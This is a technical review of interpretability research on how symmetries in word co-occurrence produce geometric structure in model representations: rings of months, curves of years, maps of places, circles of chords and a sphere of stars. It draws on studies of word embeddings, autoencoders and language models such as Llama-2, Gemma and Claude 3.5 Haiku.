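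If the seasons have the pattern $a\phi$ and the added words have the pattern $b\phi$, where $\phi$ is any wave with $K\phi = \lambda\phi$, then multiplying by *M* gives $b\lambda\phi$ for the seasons and $(a+b)\lambda\phi$ for the added words. The combined pattern is an eigenvector if $b = \mu a$ and $a + b = \mu b$, which requires $\mu^2 = \mu + 1$, so $\mu$ is 1.618 or −0.618. A model with one vector per word drops the negative solution. With the positive solution, the seasons' inner products are $0.447\,K$, a scaled copy of the erased table. The seasons therefore lie on the same saddle as before, with a radius of 0.42 instead of 0.63.

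With *h* added words per season, the factor in front of *K* becomes

$$\frac{\mu}{\mu + 2}, \qquad \mu = \frac{h + \sqrt{h^2 + 4h}}{2},$$

which is 0.85 for ten words and 0.98 for a hundred. The more seasonal words there are, the less it matters what the text says about the seasons together.

### A hidden season

In the example, the added words followed the same kernel as the seasons by fiat. Karkada and colleagues offer a reason why real words might. Suppose that every stretch of text has a time of year *t*, which nobody need mention, and that all times are equally common. Each seasonal word *i* has a favourite time $t_i$ and occurs more often near it:

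$$P(i \mid t) = P(i)\,\bigl(1 + g(t - t_i)\bigr).$$

The function *g* is symmetric and highest at zero, falls steadily towards the opposite time of year, and averages zero over the year. $t_i$ would lie in winter for "ski" and in summer for "beach".

Suppose also that two words occur independently once the time of year is fixed. Averaging over a year of length *T* then gives

$$P(i,j) = \frac{1}{T}\int P(i \mid t)\,P(j \mid t)\,dt = P(i)P(j)\,\bigl[1 + \tilde K(t_i - t_j)\bigr],$$

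$$\tilde K(\Delta) = \frac{1}{T}\int g(u)\,g(u + \Delta)\,du.$$

Multiplying out the two brackets also produces terms with a single *g*, which vanish because *g* averages zero. The remaining terms depend only on the separation between the two words' times of year. The model therefore implies, for every seasonal word, the translation symmetry that the earlier derivation had to assume. Its kernel is the overlap between a single-peaked curve and a shifted copy of itself, which shrinks steadily as the shift grows to half a year. For such a kernel, the once-a-year ring is the widest.

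The robustness comes from the number of seasonal words. With *N* such words spread over the year, each eigenvalue is a sum of *N* kernel values, so the eigenvalues and the gaps between successive rings' eigenvalues grow in proportion to *N*. Erasing the month entries changes only a 12-by-12 block, however large *N* is. No entry of $M^\star$ exceeds 2 in size, so this change can move no eigenvalue by more than 24 (Weyl's theorem). It can turn the eigenvectors by at most an angle of about the size of the change divided by the gap (the Davis–Kahan theorem). As *N* grows, this angle goes to zero, so the leading waves are nearly unchanged.

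The model simplifies by giving every word the same profile *g*, although one would expect "Christmas" to have a much sharper peak than "cold". It also leaves out everything in language except the season. Karkada and colleagues address the second simplification by adding yes-or-no attributes, such as gender or plural, that influence co-occurrence independently of the season. The two kinds of structure then occupy separate directions, and the ring remains. The 25,000-word experiment suggests that Wikipedia contains enough seasonal words for the limit to apply.

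This changes the explanation of the ring. The symmetry among the months is part of a symmetry across the whole vocabulary, and the ring depends more on the vocabulary than on the entries for pairs of months.

### Words that share too little room

Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, start instead from a shortage of dimensions and reach the same ring. A network often has to represent more features than it has dimensions, which interpretability researchers call superposition. The features' vectors then cannot all be at right angles. In the usual picture, the overlaps are noise. The network keeps them small and removes what remains with a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

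Prieto and colleagues trained an autoencoder to compress lists of which words occur in a passage. They used the 10,000 most frequent words of a Wikipedia-based corpus, leaving out function words, and about 1.6 million passages. If $x_j$ is 1 when word *j* is present and 0 otherwise, the network's estimate for word *i* is

$$\hat x_i = \mathrm{ReLU}\Bigl(\lVert w_i\rVert^2 x_i + \sum_{j \ne i} (w_i \cdot w_j)\,x_j + b_i\Bigr).$$

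The sum is the interference from the other words. If words that overlap in the network also tend to occur together, the interference moves the estimate toward the correct value. When "Christmas" is the only word in the input, the network's estimate for it is about 0.2. In 81% of the test passages that contain it, surrounding words such as "December" bring the estimate closer to 1. A passage that names all twelve months does not cause a false positive, because the months' vectors are spaced around a circle and nearly cancel when added.

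With 1,000 dimensions, the vectors for the months formed a ring in order, with words such as "Christmas" and "summer" lined up with the months they accompany. PCA on the raw word lists, without a network, gave the same ring. A linear decoder recovered which months were present with an $R^2$ of 0.98, so the network was not relying on the ReLU for them. Prieto and colleagues repeated the result on a second corpus, OpenWebText, where they found a ring for the days of the week, which helps fill the gap that Karkada and colleagues left for weekdays.

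Both accounts trace the ring to the leading eigenvectors of a table of which words occur together. In both, other seasonal words lie on the months' ring, as "winter" does in Mistral. Karkada and colleagues also give the sizes of the ripples and explain why the ring survives deletion. Prieto and colleagues study a non-linear network and give conditions under which the ring disappears.

They found these conditions in a small artificial example with twelve features correlated in a cycle. With fewer than six dimensions, the network learned a circle. With six to ten, it instead arranged the features in opposite pairs, and the ReLU removed the negative overlaps. With twelve, each feature had its own direction and the cyclic order disappeared. The months in the Wikipedia model changed similarly as the autoencoder grew, losing their order sooner than the Roman numerals did.

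Adding dimensions improves the ring in the word embedding theory, because the embeddings copy the co-occurrence table more faithfully, but it destroys the ring in the autoencoder. The difference comes from the training objectives. Word2vec is trained to reproduce the co-occurrences themselves. The autoencoder is trained to reconstruct which words are present, and it uses correlations only when it has too few dimensions to store each word separately. The same symmetry in the data can therefore produce a ring or no ring, depending on the training objective and the number of dimensions.

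Weight decay, a penalty on large weights that is common in training language models, also matters because it favours the solution that uses correlations. Giving each of 10,000 words a vector of length about 1 produces a total squared length of about 10,000, while projecting them all onto the 1,000 leading components of the data produces only 1,000. In the experiments, weight decay kept semantic clusters visible at sizes where they otherwise faded.

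Prieto and colleagues also warn that a circle can come from either correlations in the data or the way a network computes. They trained a small network to add numbers modulo 113, with each pair of numbers appearing only once, so that no two numbers were correlated. The number embeddings still contained circles, because the network computes the sums with sines and cosines. For the months, the position of "winter" and the presence of a ring in a GPT-2 that cannot do the sums both favour correlation as the cause.

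### "May", and the effect of context

The vector for May falls off the ring of months because Karkada and colleagues put their corpus in lower case, so the month shares a row of the table with the verb "may". They left the word out when they computed the principal components for the word embeddings and in the 25,000-word deletion experiment. This is reasonable, since the verb isn't tied to a season, but the published ring is partly the result of knowing which word to exclude.

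In Gemma 2 2B, the ring of months grows rounder with depth when the prompt shows which "May" is meant. When Karkada and colleagues gave the model month names alone, "May" stayed out of place through all the layers. A table with one row per spelling cannot describe this effect of context. Even with one row per sense, the network would still need some way to get from the spelling to the sense. The theory does not explain that step, which Karkada and colleagues name as an open problem.

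Context also affects where the ring appears. Engels and colleagues plotted the months and days at every layer of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B and saw circles in the first two principal components at many layers but not all. In GPT-2 the ring usually lay in the second and third components, because the first measured how strongly the cluster was active, so the whole figure was something like a cone. When Gupta and colleagues gave Llama sentences that combined a clock time with a day, the first component followed the clock time and the days' ring lay in the next two. These results don't contradict the derivation, which concerns the positions of the months or days relative to one another. But the ring is in the first two components only once the researcher has fixed or averaged out everything else that varies.

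### From word embeddings to transformers

Three kinds of evidence support extending the account to transformers, the kind of network behind all these language models, though no proof connects a transformer's activations to the co-occurrence table. The arrangement of the months in Gemma matches the prediction. The same ring appears in GPT-2, Mistral and Llama, which differ in size and training data. Karkada and colleagues also point to earlier studies in which language models learned simple correlations between words before more complicated ones, so later learning may build on a geometry already in place.

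Prieto and colleagues also trained a small transformer, which developed a ring of months in its output weights. But its task was to list the words that had appeared so far in the text, which is much closer to their autoencoder's task than to predicting the next word, so the ring is weaker support for the account than it first appears.

The hidden-season argument seems more likely to carry over to language models. Gemma 2 2B has 2,304 dimensions for a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens, or less than 1%, which is far too few to copy a whole table exactly. The deletion experiment worked with 4%, and its explanation needs only the few leading waves. The same experiment on a transformer is missing. It would involve training a language model from scratch on text with no passage that mentions two months together, then looking for the ring.

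## Why can maps and dates be read out of models trained only on text?

Unlike the months of the year, historical dates and map positions don't form a cycle. In the best-known study of these open-ended concepts, Gurnee and Tegmark used probes to recover the positions of places and the dates of people and events from the activations of Llama-2. They took this as evidence that language models learn more than "superficial statistics". Karkada and colleagues later derived much of the same geometry from word counts, which makes it harder to say what a successful probe shows.

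### Places and dates in Llama-2

Gurnee and Tegmark built six datasets of names and fitted a ridge probe to the activations at each layer. The table gives the probes' $R^2$ on held-out names at a layer 60% of the way through the network. An $R^2$ of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means the probe does no better than always guessing the average.

| Dataset | Names | Target | Llama-2 7B | Llama-2 70B |
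|---|---|---|---|---|
| World places | 39,585 | latitude, longitude | 0.881 | 0.911 |
| US places | 29,997 | latitude, longitude | 0.799 | 0.864 |
| New York City places | 19,838 | latitude, longitude | 0.219 | 0.359 |
| Historical figures | 37,539 | year of death | 0.785 | 0.835 |
| Songs, films and books | 31,321 | release date | 0.788 | 0.885 |
| *New York Times* headlines | 28,389 | publication date | 0.564 | 0.746 |

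The linear probe's accuracy rose through the first half of the layers and then levelled off. Replacing it with a small neural network helped very little, raising accuracy from 0.911 to 0.926 for world places in the 70B model. Asking the model for a place's coordinates before giving its name made almost no difference, but putting ten random tokens before the name lowered accuracy considerably.

Gurnee and Tegmark tested their probes on countries left out of the fit, to check that the probes had not built the map themselves. They scored each place by the share of other places whose predicted positions lay closer to its true location than its own did, which would be 0.5 for random guesses. For the 70B model, this error rose from 0.071 to 0.164 when the country was left out. The probes tended to put a left-out country in the right direction but at the wrong distance. Gurnee and Tegmark called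 this weak evidence that the model has its own geometry and the probes memorise only the conversion to human coordinates. They conceded that yes-or-no features for regions that don't follow national borders could produce the same result.

Gurnee and Tegmark also found single neurons whose weights pointed in nearly the same direction as a probe. Setting one such neuron in the 7B model to different values changed the model's prediction of the decade in which a song, film or book appeared. Switching off a "space neuron" worsened predictions most where the next token was a climate classification. They concluded from these results that the models have "basic ingredients of a world model", but only conjectured that a fuller causal model lies behind them.

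### A timeline has two ends

As with the months, the statistical account begins with a kernel. Years close together co-occur more than years far apart, and Karkada and colleagues found that the Wikipedia counts for years fit a decaying exponential plus a constant. But years, unlike months, don't wrap round. The proof that waves are eigenvectors relied on every item having the same pattern of neighbours on both sides, so it doesn't carry over exactly to years, where the first and last have neighbours on one side only.

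The exponential kernel still allows an exact solution. Stretch the timeline over the interval from −1 to 1 and treat it as continuous. Multiplying the table by a pattern $\phi$ then becomes

$$(K\phi)(x) = \int_{-1}^{1} e^{-|x-y|/\sigma}\,\phi(y)\,dy.$$

Differentiating $K\phi$ twice gives $K\phi/\sigma^2 - 2\phi/\sigma$. If $\phi$ is an eigenvector, so that $K\phi = \lambda\phi$, this becomes $\phi'' = -k^2\phi$ with $\lambda = 2\sigma/(1+\sigma^2k^2)$. So the eigenvectors are still sine and cosine waves, and their eigenvalues follow the same formula as for the months.

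The ends determine which frequencies are possible. At the last year every other year lies earlier, so moving slightly later weakens all the co-occurrences at the same rate. This forces $\phi'(1) = -\phi(1)/\sigma$, and for $\phi = \sin kx$ it gives $\tan k = -\sigma k$. The cosines need a different condition because PCA subtracts the average, which a cosine on an open line generally has. Karkada and colleagues' Proposition 3 combines the two cases:

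$$k_n = \begin{cases} \dfrac{(n+1)\pi}{2} - \arctan(\sigma k_n) & n \text{ odd (sines)}\\[2ex] \dfrac{n\pi}{2} + \arctan\!\left(\dfrac{k_n}{1+\sigma(1+\sigma)k_n^2}\right) & n \text{ even (cosines)} \end{cases}$$

The $n$th wave completes $k_n/\pi$ cycles over the timeline. If co-occurrence falls by a factor of *e* over a quarter of the span ($\sigma = 1/2$), the first four waves complete 0.73, 1.11, 1.62 and 2.06 cycles, whereas on a ring they would complete 1, 1, 2 and 2. Because the sine and cosine no longer have the same frequency, they also differ in size, and the standard deviations of the four components are in the ratio 1 : 0.76 : 0.56 : 0.45.

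The first component rises through most of the timeline and turns back slightly near both ends. The second is high in the middle and low towards the ends. Plotted against each other, they trace a horseshoe with its tips bent inwards. Other pairs of components trace Lissajous curves that, unlike those of the calendar dates, don't close.

Wikipedia embeddings for the years 1700 to 2020 followed these curves, with kinks at the two world wars. Karkada and colleagues attribute the kinks to the many articles about the wars, which make those years unlike others and so break the symmetry. The years formed a similar curve in Gemma 2 2B when the prompt was "In the year" followed by the number. But 1735, 1835 and 1935 also had similar vectors, because Gemma's tokenizer splits a year into digits. A kernel that depends only on the time between two years can't produce that pattern.

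### Reading a date off the waves

None of these components is a date. A linear probe returns a weighted sum of components, though, and a sum of waves can come close to a straight line. On a closed cycle, with *x* running from −1 to 1, the Fourier series is

$$x = \frac{2}{\pi}\left(\sin \pi x - \tfrac{1}{2}\sin 2\pi x + \tfrac{1}{3}\sin 3\pi x - \dots\right).$$

The embedding contains each of these sines at some amplitude. The probe has to divide each coefficient in the series by that amplitude and add the results. If it sees only the leading principal components, it loses the fast waves, and the terms it cannot include are its error. After *m* sines, the missing share of the variance is

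$$\frac{6}{\pi^2}\sum_{n>m}\frac{1}{n^2} \approx \frac{6}{\pi^2 m}.$$

One sine wave gives an $R^2$ of 0.61, two give 0.76, five give 0.89 and ten give 0.94. This requires the slow waves to have the largest amplitudes, so that PCA keeps them first.

Karkada and colleagues' Proposition 4 extends the argument to *D* dimensions. With *r* principal components, some linear probe achieves a relative squared error of at most

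$$\varepsilon^2(r) \le \frac{6}{\pi^2}\left(\left(\frac{r}{V_D}\right)^{1/D} - \frac{\sqrt{D}}{2}\right)^{-1},$$

where $V_1 = 2$ and $V_2 = \pi$. The error therefore scales as $r^{-1/D}$. The exponent depends on *D* because a plane has many more slow waves than a line, running in all directions, and the probe needs them all before it can use faster ones. Halving the error takes about twice as many components for dates and four times as many for maps. To guarantee an error of 12%, the formula requires 11 components in one dimension and about 100 in two.

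They tested the predicted rate on the embeddings of the years 1900 to 2020, fitting probes to 60 random years and testing on 60 others, 100 times for each number of components *r*. They report that the error fell at that rate. At 60 components, the probe could match any 60 labels exactly, so the training error fell to zero and the test error rose sharply. A ridge penalty removed that peak.

The match is less direct than it looks, because the proposition assumes a closed cycle. On a cycle, *x* has to jump from 1 back to −1 where the ends meet, and sums of waves approximate jumps badly. An ideal open timeline has no jump, and with $\sigma = 1/2$ its first wave alone gives an $R^2$ of 0.92, while its first two sines give 0.98. If the real years follow the slower rate, something else must be limiting the probe, perhaps noise in the faster components.

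The waves also suggest another explanation for one of Gurnee and Tegmark's results. Their probes needed far fewer of the leading principal components to get the order of places and dates right than to get the values right. They took this gap as evidence that the model represents space and time explicitly, in its own coordinates. Slow waves would produce the same gap, because they put most items in roughly the right order, while the fast waves correct the spacing between them.

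### Forty-eight states

Real places are not evenly spaced, so no formula gives the eigenvectors of their co-occurrence table. Karkada and colleagues made up a table for the 48 contiguous US states, with entries $10\,e^{-d/20}$, where *d* is roughly the distance in degrees between two states' centres. They chose the 10 and the 20 by eye and computed the eigenvectors numerically. The leading eigenvectors vary slowly across the country, much like plane waves.

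They compared these patterns with the principal components of three sets of vectors: word embeddings from Wikipedia, sentence vectors from EmbeddingGemma, and activations from Gemma 2 2B. All three showed similar slow variation. In Gemma 2 2B they had to skip the first component, which separated states with two-token names, such as New York and West Virginia, from the rest. They judged the agreement by looking at maps, so it supports the account only qualitatively. Their tables of inner products also contained kinds of meaning other than geography.

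Word embeddings with few dimensions reproduced the geography more accurately than those with many. This fits the explanation that months form a ring because of a hidden variable, the season. For places, the hidden variable would be the region.

### Maps from newspapers and novels

Psychologists drew maps from word counts long before large language models. Louwerse and Zwaan (2009), in *Language Encodes Geographical Information*, used latent semantic analysis to measure how similarly newspapers used the names of the 50 largest US cities. This method compresses a table of word counts, much as word embeddings do. They then placed the cities in a plane so that those with similarly used names lay close together. These coordinates correlated with the true longitudes and latitudes, and direct co-occurrence counts gave the same finding. *Representing Spatial Structure Through Maps and Language* (2012)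 repeated the exercise on *The Lord of the Rings* and recovered the layout of Middle-earth. Avery, Goldstone and Jones (2020), in *Reconstructing Maps from Text*, call such results surprising because these models have no perceptual contact with the places.

*Spatial representations without spatial computations* (2022) points out that the newspaper text did not show which direction on the map was latitude and which was longitude, or whether the map was mirrored. Inner products do not determine a map's rotation or reflection, so even a perfect map recovered from them needs labels before anyone can read a latitude from it. A linear probe gets these labels from its training data.

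Gurnee and Tegmark set this work aside because it covered only a few hundred well-known cities and found fairly weak correlations. They did not test word embeddings on their own datasets.

### What Llama adds to word statistics

Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, ran that comparison on the world places and the historical figures. He represented each name by the average of its words' vectors from GloVe, word2vec or fastText, three standard sets of word embeddings, and kept the original split between training and test names. Probes of these averages reached an $R^2$ of 0.50 to 0.59 on coordinates and 0.42 to 0.57 on year of death. His probes of Llama-2-7B reached 0.87 and 0.78, reproducing the published result.

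Some of that gap comes from names rather than geography. Averaging the vectors of "San" and "Jose" cannot tell a probe which San Jose is meant. So Barenholtz also tried vectors trained on Wikipedia's links, with one vector for each article. For the names that have such vectors, the results were:

| | Places, $R^2$ (latitude / longitude) | Places, median error | Year of death, $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
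| GloVe, averaged words | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 km | 0.54 |
| Wikipedia article vectors | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.80 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 km | 0.74 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 km | 0.82 |

The article vectors match Llama on dates within the uncertainty. They match Pythia on places by $R^2$, although their typical error is twice as large. The comparison favours the article vectors in one respect, because each vector already belongs to the right place or person, whereas a language model has to identify the place or person from the name. The vectors also come from Wikipedia, the source of the place names.

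The statistics of text can encode location because the words around a place's name vary with its region. Barenholtz found that names of eastern places lie closer to British spellings such as "learnt" and "organising", names of western places to "ucla" and "purdue", and names of southern places to "dengue".

He also examined what kind of accuracy Llama adds. Guessing the average position of the places in each place's country would give an $R^2$ of 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude, well above Llama's. An $R^2$ of 0.88 across the world can therefore come mostly from getting the country right. Within countries, the correlation between Llama's predicted and true latitudes was only 0.35, compared with 0.06 for GloVe. Within centuries, no model ordered historical figures by date of death much better than chance.

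Barenholtz concludes that decoding accuracy alone cannot distinguish a representation of the world from associations between words. That seems right, but one of his analyses is stronger evidence for geography in Llama-2-7B than his summary indicates. He subtracted from the activations everything predictable from a place's country, then fitted a new probe. The overall $R^2$ fell to 0.01, but within countries the new probe's predictions correlated with the truth at 0.55 for latitude and 0.53 for longitude. The original probe had missed much of this within-country information, since most of its score depended on separating countries. When he also subtracted what the word vectors could predict, the correlations fell only to 0.46 and 0.39. So Llama-2-7B contains some information about local geography that averaged word vectors lack, although better static vectors might account for more of it.

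His other result is weaker evidence against a stored map. When he left a whole continent out of the fitting, every model did worse on it than guessing the average position. But a map made of waves would also fail this test, because its coordinates bend and a linear probe fitted to one part need not work on another. The failure is evidence against a flat map with straight axes, but it doesn't rule out a curved one.

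### A ruler for counting characters

Word co-occurrence counts can't explain every curve of this sort. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) studies how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model from Anthropic, breaks lines in fixed-width text. To do this, the model has to track how many characters the current line already contains. The word "called" may end at character 42 in one line and at character 17 in another, so a table of which words co-occur doesn't contain this number.

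Gurnee and colleagues averaged the activations for each count from 1 to 150 and found that the averages form a twisting curve, with 95% of its variance in six dimensions. A linear probe predicted the count with an $R^2$ of 0.985 even though the averages don't lie on a straight line. Replacing the six-dimensional part of an activation with the average for another count changed whether the model broke the line.

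One explanation for the twists is that they are a compromise between using few dimensions and keeping positions distinguishable. Fitting 150 distinguishable positions along a straight line would take either very long vectors or very small gaps between neighbours, while giving each count its own direction would take 150 dimensions. In a toy version of the problem, points on a circle should resemble their neighbours and be orthogonal to all others. The matrix of desired similarities is circulant, so its eigenvectors are Fourier modes, and keeping only the few with the largest eigenvalues produces a rippled curve. As two points on this curve move apart, their similarity falls below zero and then rises again. The same "ringing" appears in Haiku.

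The algebra is the same as for the months, but here the similarities come from what the task requires. Whether the next word fits depends on the difference between the line's width and the count, and Haiku's attention heads compare the two by rotating one curve onto the other at a fixed offset. This is possible because a rotation can slide a curve made of Fourier modes along itself, which it cannot do with an arbitrary bent curve. *The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers* also suggests that the geometry comes from the task. In a small transformer trained on line breaks, the counting curve formed abruptly as the predictions became accurate, and removing its subspace earlier in training had no effect.

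### Telling a stored map from inherited statistics

Co-occurrence that depends only on distance already contains a map, so "map or statistics" is partly a false choice. The useful question is whether a model's geography goes beyond what the words around each name provide. Barenholtz proposes testing word embeddings on the same items as every probe, then asking whether the model's advantage is a finer version of the same sorting or different in kind. The neurons Gurnee and Tegmark found don't settle this, because a network could also use a direction it inherited from word counts.

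Deleting data would not settle the question either. If the months still form a ring when all counts of months appearing together are removed, a map would presumably still form after removing every sentence that names two cities, because regional vocabulary would still indicate where each city is.

A better test would use places whose location doesn't match the vocabulary of texts about them, as Barenholtz also suggests. French Guiana is one candidate, because it borders Brazil but texts about it mention France, the euro and French elections. A model that had learned only which words appear near its name should place it too close to Europe. Such places are few, and a large model has read their coordinates many times, so a cleaner test would train a small model on text that includes invented towns. Some passages would state where each town lies, and the rest would describe it in the vocabulary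 of another region. A probe fitted on ordinary places would then show whether the town's position follows the stated location or the vocabulary.

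## What shapes do other symmetries predict?

Months lie on a circle, years on a line and places on a plane, but all three have shift symmetry. Other families of words have other symmetries. For example, chords can be transposed or turned upside down, and the whole sky can be rotated. Storan and colleagues extend the derivation by Karkada and colleagues to such symmetries. They prove that the symmetry group still determines which shapes the embeddings can combine, and the kernel determines how large each shape is.

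### Irreducible representations

Each ring of months assigns a rotation to every calendar shift (30 degrees per month for the once-a-year ring), and combining two shifts has the same effect as combining their rotations. Mathematicians call such an assignment of matrices to transformations a representation of the group. (The usual abbreviation for the irreducible kind, irrep, avoids confusion with a network's representations.)

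A representation is irreducible if no smaller part of its space stays in place under all the transformations. The plane of a ring is irreducible because a 30-degree turn moves every line through the centre to a different line. The four-dimensional space that holds two rings is not, because each ring turns within its own plane. Over the real numbers, the calendar's only irreducible representations (irreps) are the rings, the alternating wave and the constant.

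The proof for other groups resembles the trigonometry for the months. Suppose exactly one transformation takes any given word to any other. Choose a starting word and label every word by the transformation *g* that reaches it. Invariance then means that the entry for *g* and *h* depends only on the step between them, so $M^\star_{g,h} = C(g^{-1}h)$. Now take an irrep $\rho$ with *d* dimensions and multiply the table by the pattern $\rho(h)u$, where *u* is a fixed vector:

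$$\sum_h C(g^{-1}h)\,\rho(h)u = \rho(g)\Bigl[\sum_k C(k)\,\rho(k)\Bigr]u.$$

The bracket is a small *d*-by-*d* matrix. If *u* is one of its eigenvectors, with eigenvalue $\lambda$, the right-hand side equals $\lambda\rho(g)u$. Each of the *d* coordinates of $\rho(g)u$ is then an eigenvector of the whole table, and all *d* have the same eigenvalue. For *n* words, the square-root rule gives word *g* the coordinates

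$$\sqrt{\frac{\lambda d}{n}}\;\rho(g)u.$$

For the months this is the ring of radius $\sqrt{2\lambda_k/12}$. The kernel affects the geometry through $\lambda$, which sets the size, and through *u*, which matters for the chords below.

### Months in a smaller corpus

Storan and colleagues first repeated the months test on text8, a sample of 17 million words from Wikipedia. They kept "may" only where it stood next to a number or another month, which reduced its count from 19,115 to 3,129. The average for each separation explained most of the variation in the table ($R^2$ = 0.87).

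They then rotated the predicted positions to fit the measured ones and took the cosine of the angle between each month's two positions. Over the first four principal components, the average cosine was 0.96, or 0.90 without the filter for "may". When they shuffled the names of the months, it was 0.35.

As in the earlier test on Wikipedia embeddings, the prediction and the measurement come from the same table, so the cosine shows only how little departures from symmetry change the shape. Exact symmetry would give the main ring two equal eigenvalues, but they are 2.17 and 1.59, so the ring is an oval about 14% narrower in one direction. The median step between months is 31 degrees on this ring and 66 degrees on the twice-a-year ring, instead of the 30 and 60 degrees that exact symmetry would give.

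### Twenty-four chords

A triad is a chord of three notes. C major consists of C, E and G. E is four semitones above C (a semitone is the step from one piano key to the next), and G is three above E. In a minor triad the three-semitone gap comes first. Each kind can start on any of twelve notes, so there are 24 major and minor triads.

Transposition moves every note of a chord up by the same number of semitones. Inversion, in the sense used here, mirrors the notes, which swaps the two gaps between them and turns major chords into minor ones and vice versa. The twelve transpositions and twelve inversions form a group called T/I, which has the same structure as the rotations and reflections of a regular twelve-sided polygon. For any two major or minor triads, exactly one of the 24 transformations takes the first to the second. Unlike calendar shifts, these transformations do not always commute.

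Storan and colleagues extracted 24,374 chords from 371 Bach chorales and counted which ones occurred within three positions of each other. The table of these counts for the 24 triads has 300 free entries if no symmetry is assumed. Invariance under transposition reduces this to 26, and averaging the entries that it makes equal gives an $R^2$ of 0.830. Adding inversion leaves 19, because pairs of minor chords must then have the same seven values as pairs of major chords, and $R^2$ falls only slightly, to 0.822. None of 2,000 random relabellings of the chords came close to that figure.

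The theory predicts that each important plane contains two circles of equal radius, one for the major chords and one for the minor chords. The angle between the circles comes from *u*, so it depends on the corpus. The leading plane in the Bach data matches this prediction with a cosine of 0.98, compared with 0.40 for shuffled chords. The next two planes reach 0.94 and 0.80.

On the leading plane, each semitone is a turn of 150 degrees. A fifth is seven semitones, or 1,050 degrees, which is 30 degrees short of three full turns. The neighbours of C are therefore F and G, each a fifth away, while C sharp lies almost opposite. This arrangement is the circle of fifths. In *Chord Embeddings*, Lahnala, Kambhatla and colleagues (2021) had already found it in embeddings learned from popular songs, and attributed it to chords that often occur together.

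Storan and colleagues also found the two circles in ChordBERT, a small transformer trained on chord sequences, with a cosine of 0.91. Here they estimated the kernel from the network's own activations, at a layer they picked because the pattern was strong there. This shows that the activations are nearly symmetric, but it doesn't predict the activations from the music.

### Why chords skip round the circle and months do not

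Both families have a twelvefold cycle and the same list of rings. The difference lies in which items keep company. Take a simple kernel with 1 for an item paired with itself, 0.5 for its two closest companions and 0 for the rest. For months, the companions are one month away. For major chords, they are a fifth away, up or down. The formula for $\lambda_k$ gives:

| Cycles *k* | Months | Major chords |
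|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.87 | 0.13 |
| 2 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.13 | 1.87 |

The two columns are the same except that *k* = 1 and *k* = 5 are swapped. Moving in fifths passes through all twelve notes before returning to the start, so listing the chords in that order turns their kernel into the months' kernel. For chords, the simple kernel also puts *k* = 5, 2 and 3 first, in the same order as Bach's three leading planes.

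Only *k* = 1 and *k* = 5 place all twelve items at distinct points on a circle, because the rings with two, three or four cycles put several items on the same point. The symmetry allows only these two orders, and the kernel determines which one appears.

Music also allows a more direct test, because moving every piece to the same key removes the symmetry. In *JamBot*, Brunner, Wang and colleagues (2017) trained an LSTM to predict the next chord, with each chord represented only by an arbitrary number. After training on 100,000 songs in their original keys, the embeddings of the major chords formed the circle of fifths. After training on 80,000 songs shifted to C major or its relative minor, the circle did not appear, and chords that shared two notes lay close together instead.

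We would expect this from the theory, since shifted songs favour a few chords and no longer use all keys equally. But the comparison is flawed, because the shifted songs used some major chords so rarely that they fell outside the 50-chord vocabulary, which made a complete circle impossible. *Emergent Tonal Structure in Learned Chord Embeddings* (2026) gives some support, finding that models trained on augmented data generally had a clearer circle of fifths than models trained without augmentation. Augmentation in music usually means adding copies of each piece in other keys, which would strengthen the symmetry.

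### Which group do the chords have?

More than one group acts on the 24 triads. *Musical Actions of Dihedral Groups* (Crans, Fiore and Satyendra, 2007) describes a second group of 24 transformations, called PLR after its three basic moves. Each move changes a major triad into a minor one, or the reverse, while keeping two notes. R, for instance, takes C major to A minor. *Non-Commutative Homometry in the Dihedral Groups* (2017) presents T/I and PLR as the left and right actions of the same abstract group. They therefore have the same irreps but predict different embeddings.

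Invariance under PLR would require major chords to move up while minor chords move down. C major would have to occur near A minor as often as G major occurs near D minor, and Bach's chorales do not follow this pattern. Storan and colleagues compared several such hypotheses by averaging the table accordingly:

| Assumed symmetry | Free numbers | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Transposition only | 26 | 0.830 |
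| T/I (transposition and inversion) | 19 | 0.822 |
| PLR | 19 | 0.442 |
| Major and minor chords shift independently | 15 | 0.440 |
| One cycle of 24, alternating major and minor | 13 | 0.699 |
| T/I, with the entries depending only on a "distance" | 9 | 0.435 |
| Each major chord merged with its relative minor | 7 | 0.632 |

For months of the year, saying that co-occurrence depends on separation is the same as saying that it depends on distance. For a group whose members don't commute, dependence on distance is a much stronger assumption. It would mean that C major is as likely to occur near A minor as near E-flat minor, a remote chord. The low score in the "distance" row shows that the right way to generalise the theory is through invariance rather than distance.

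When one hypothesis relaxes another, its extra free parameters can only raise these scores, so Storan and colleagues also fitted each hypothesis to half the chorales and predicted the embeddings of the other half. The raw table, with 300 entries, did best, but only by a small margin. T/I reached a cosine of 0.892 with 12 chorales, whereas the raw table needed about 50 to match it, and a wrong symmetry would not reduce the data needed like this.

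Researchers might choose a symmetry after seeing the geometry. That concern partly applies here, because Storan and colleagues thought of merging relative chords when they looked at their own plot. It applies less to T/I, which comes from music theory that predates the embeddings and had less freedom to fit the data than at least one other hypothesis.

### The sky as a sphere

The celestial sphere has a continuous symmetry. *Sky sphere representation in language models* (Berdnikov and Liokumovich, 2026) examines whether large language models place celestial objects on a sphere. Berdnikov and Liokumovich used 85 bright stars, all 88 official constellations and 15 other objects such as galaxies. They put each name into 25 prompts of the form "the closest constellation to X is" and recorded the activations of seven open models with 32 to 235 billion parameters.

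They fitted a linear function from the top eight principal components to the objects' positions on a unit sphere, leaving out the object being predicted each time. In six of the seven models, the best $R^2$ values were between 0.65 and 0.85, and the lowest median errors were between 12 and 21 degrees. For comparison, a typical constellation has a radius of 10 to 15 degrees.

They also tested two alternative shapes. A flat star chart has an edge where the celestial equivalent of longitude jumps from 360 degrees to 0, and they found no trace of that coordinate in the top components. A three-dimensional map would place distant stars farther from the centre, but distance from the centre had no consistent relation to distance from Earth.

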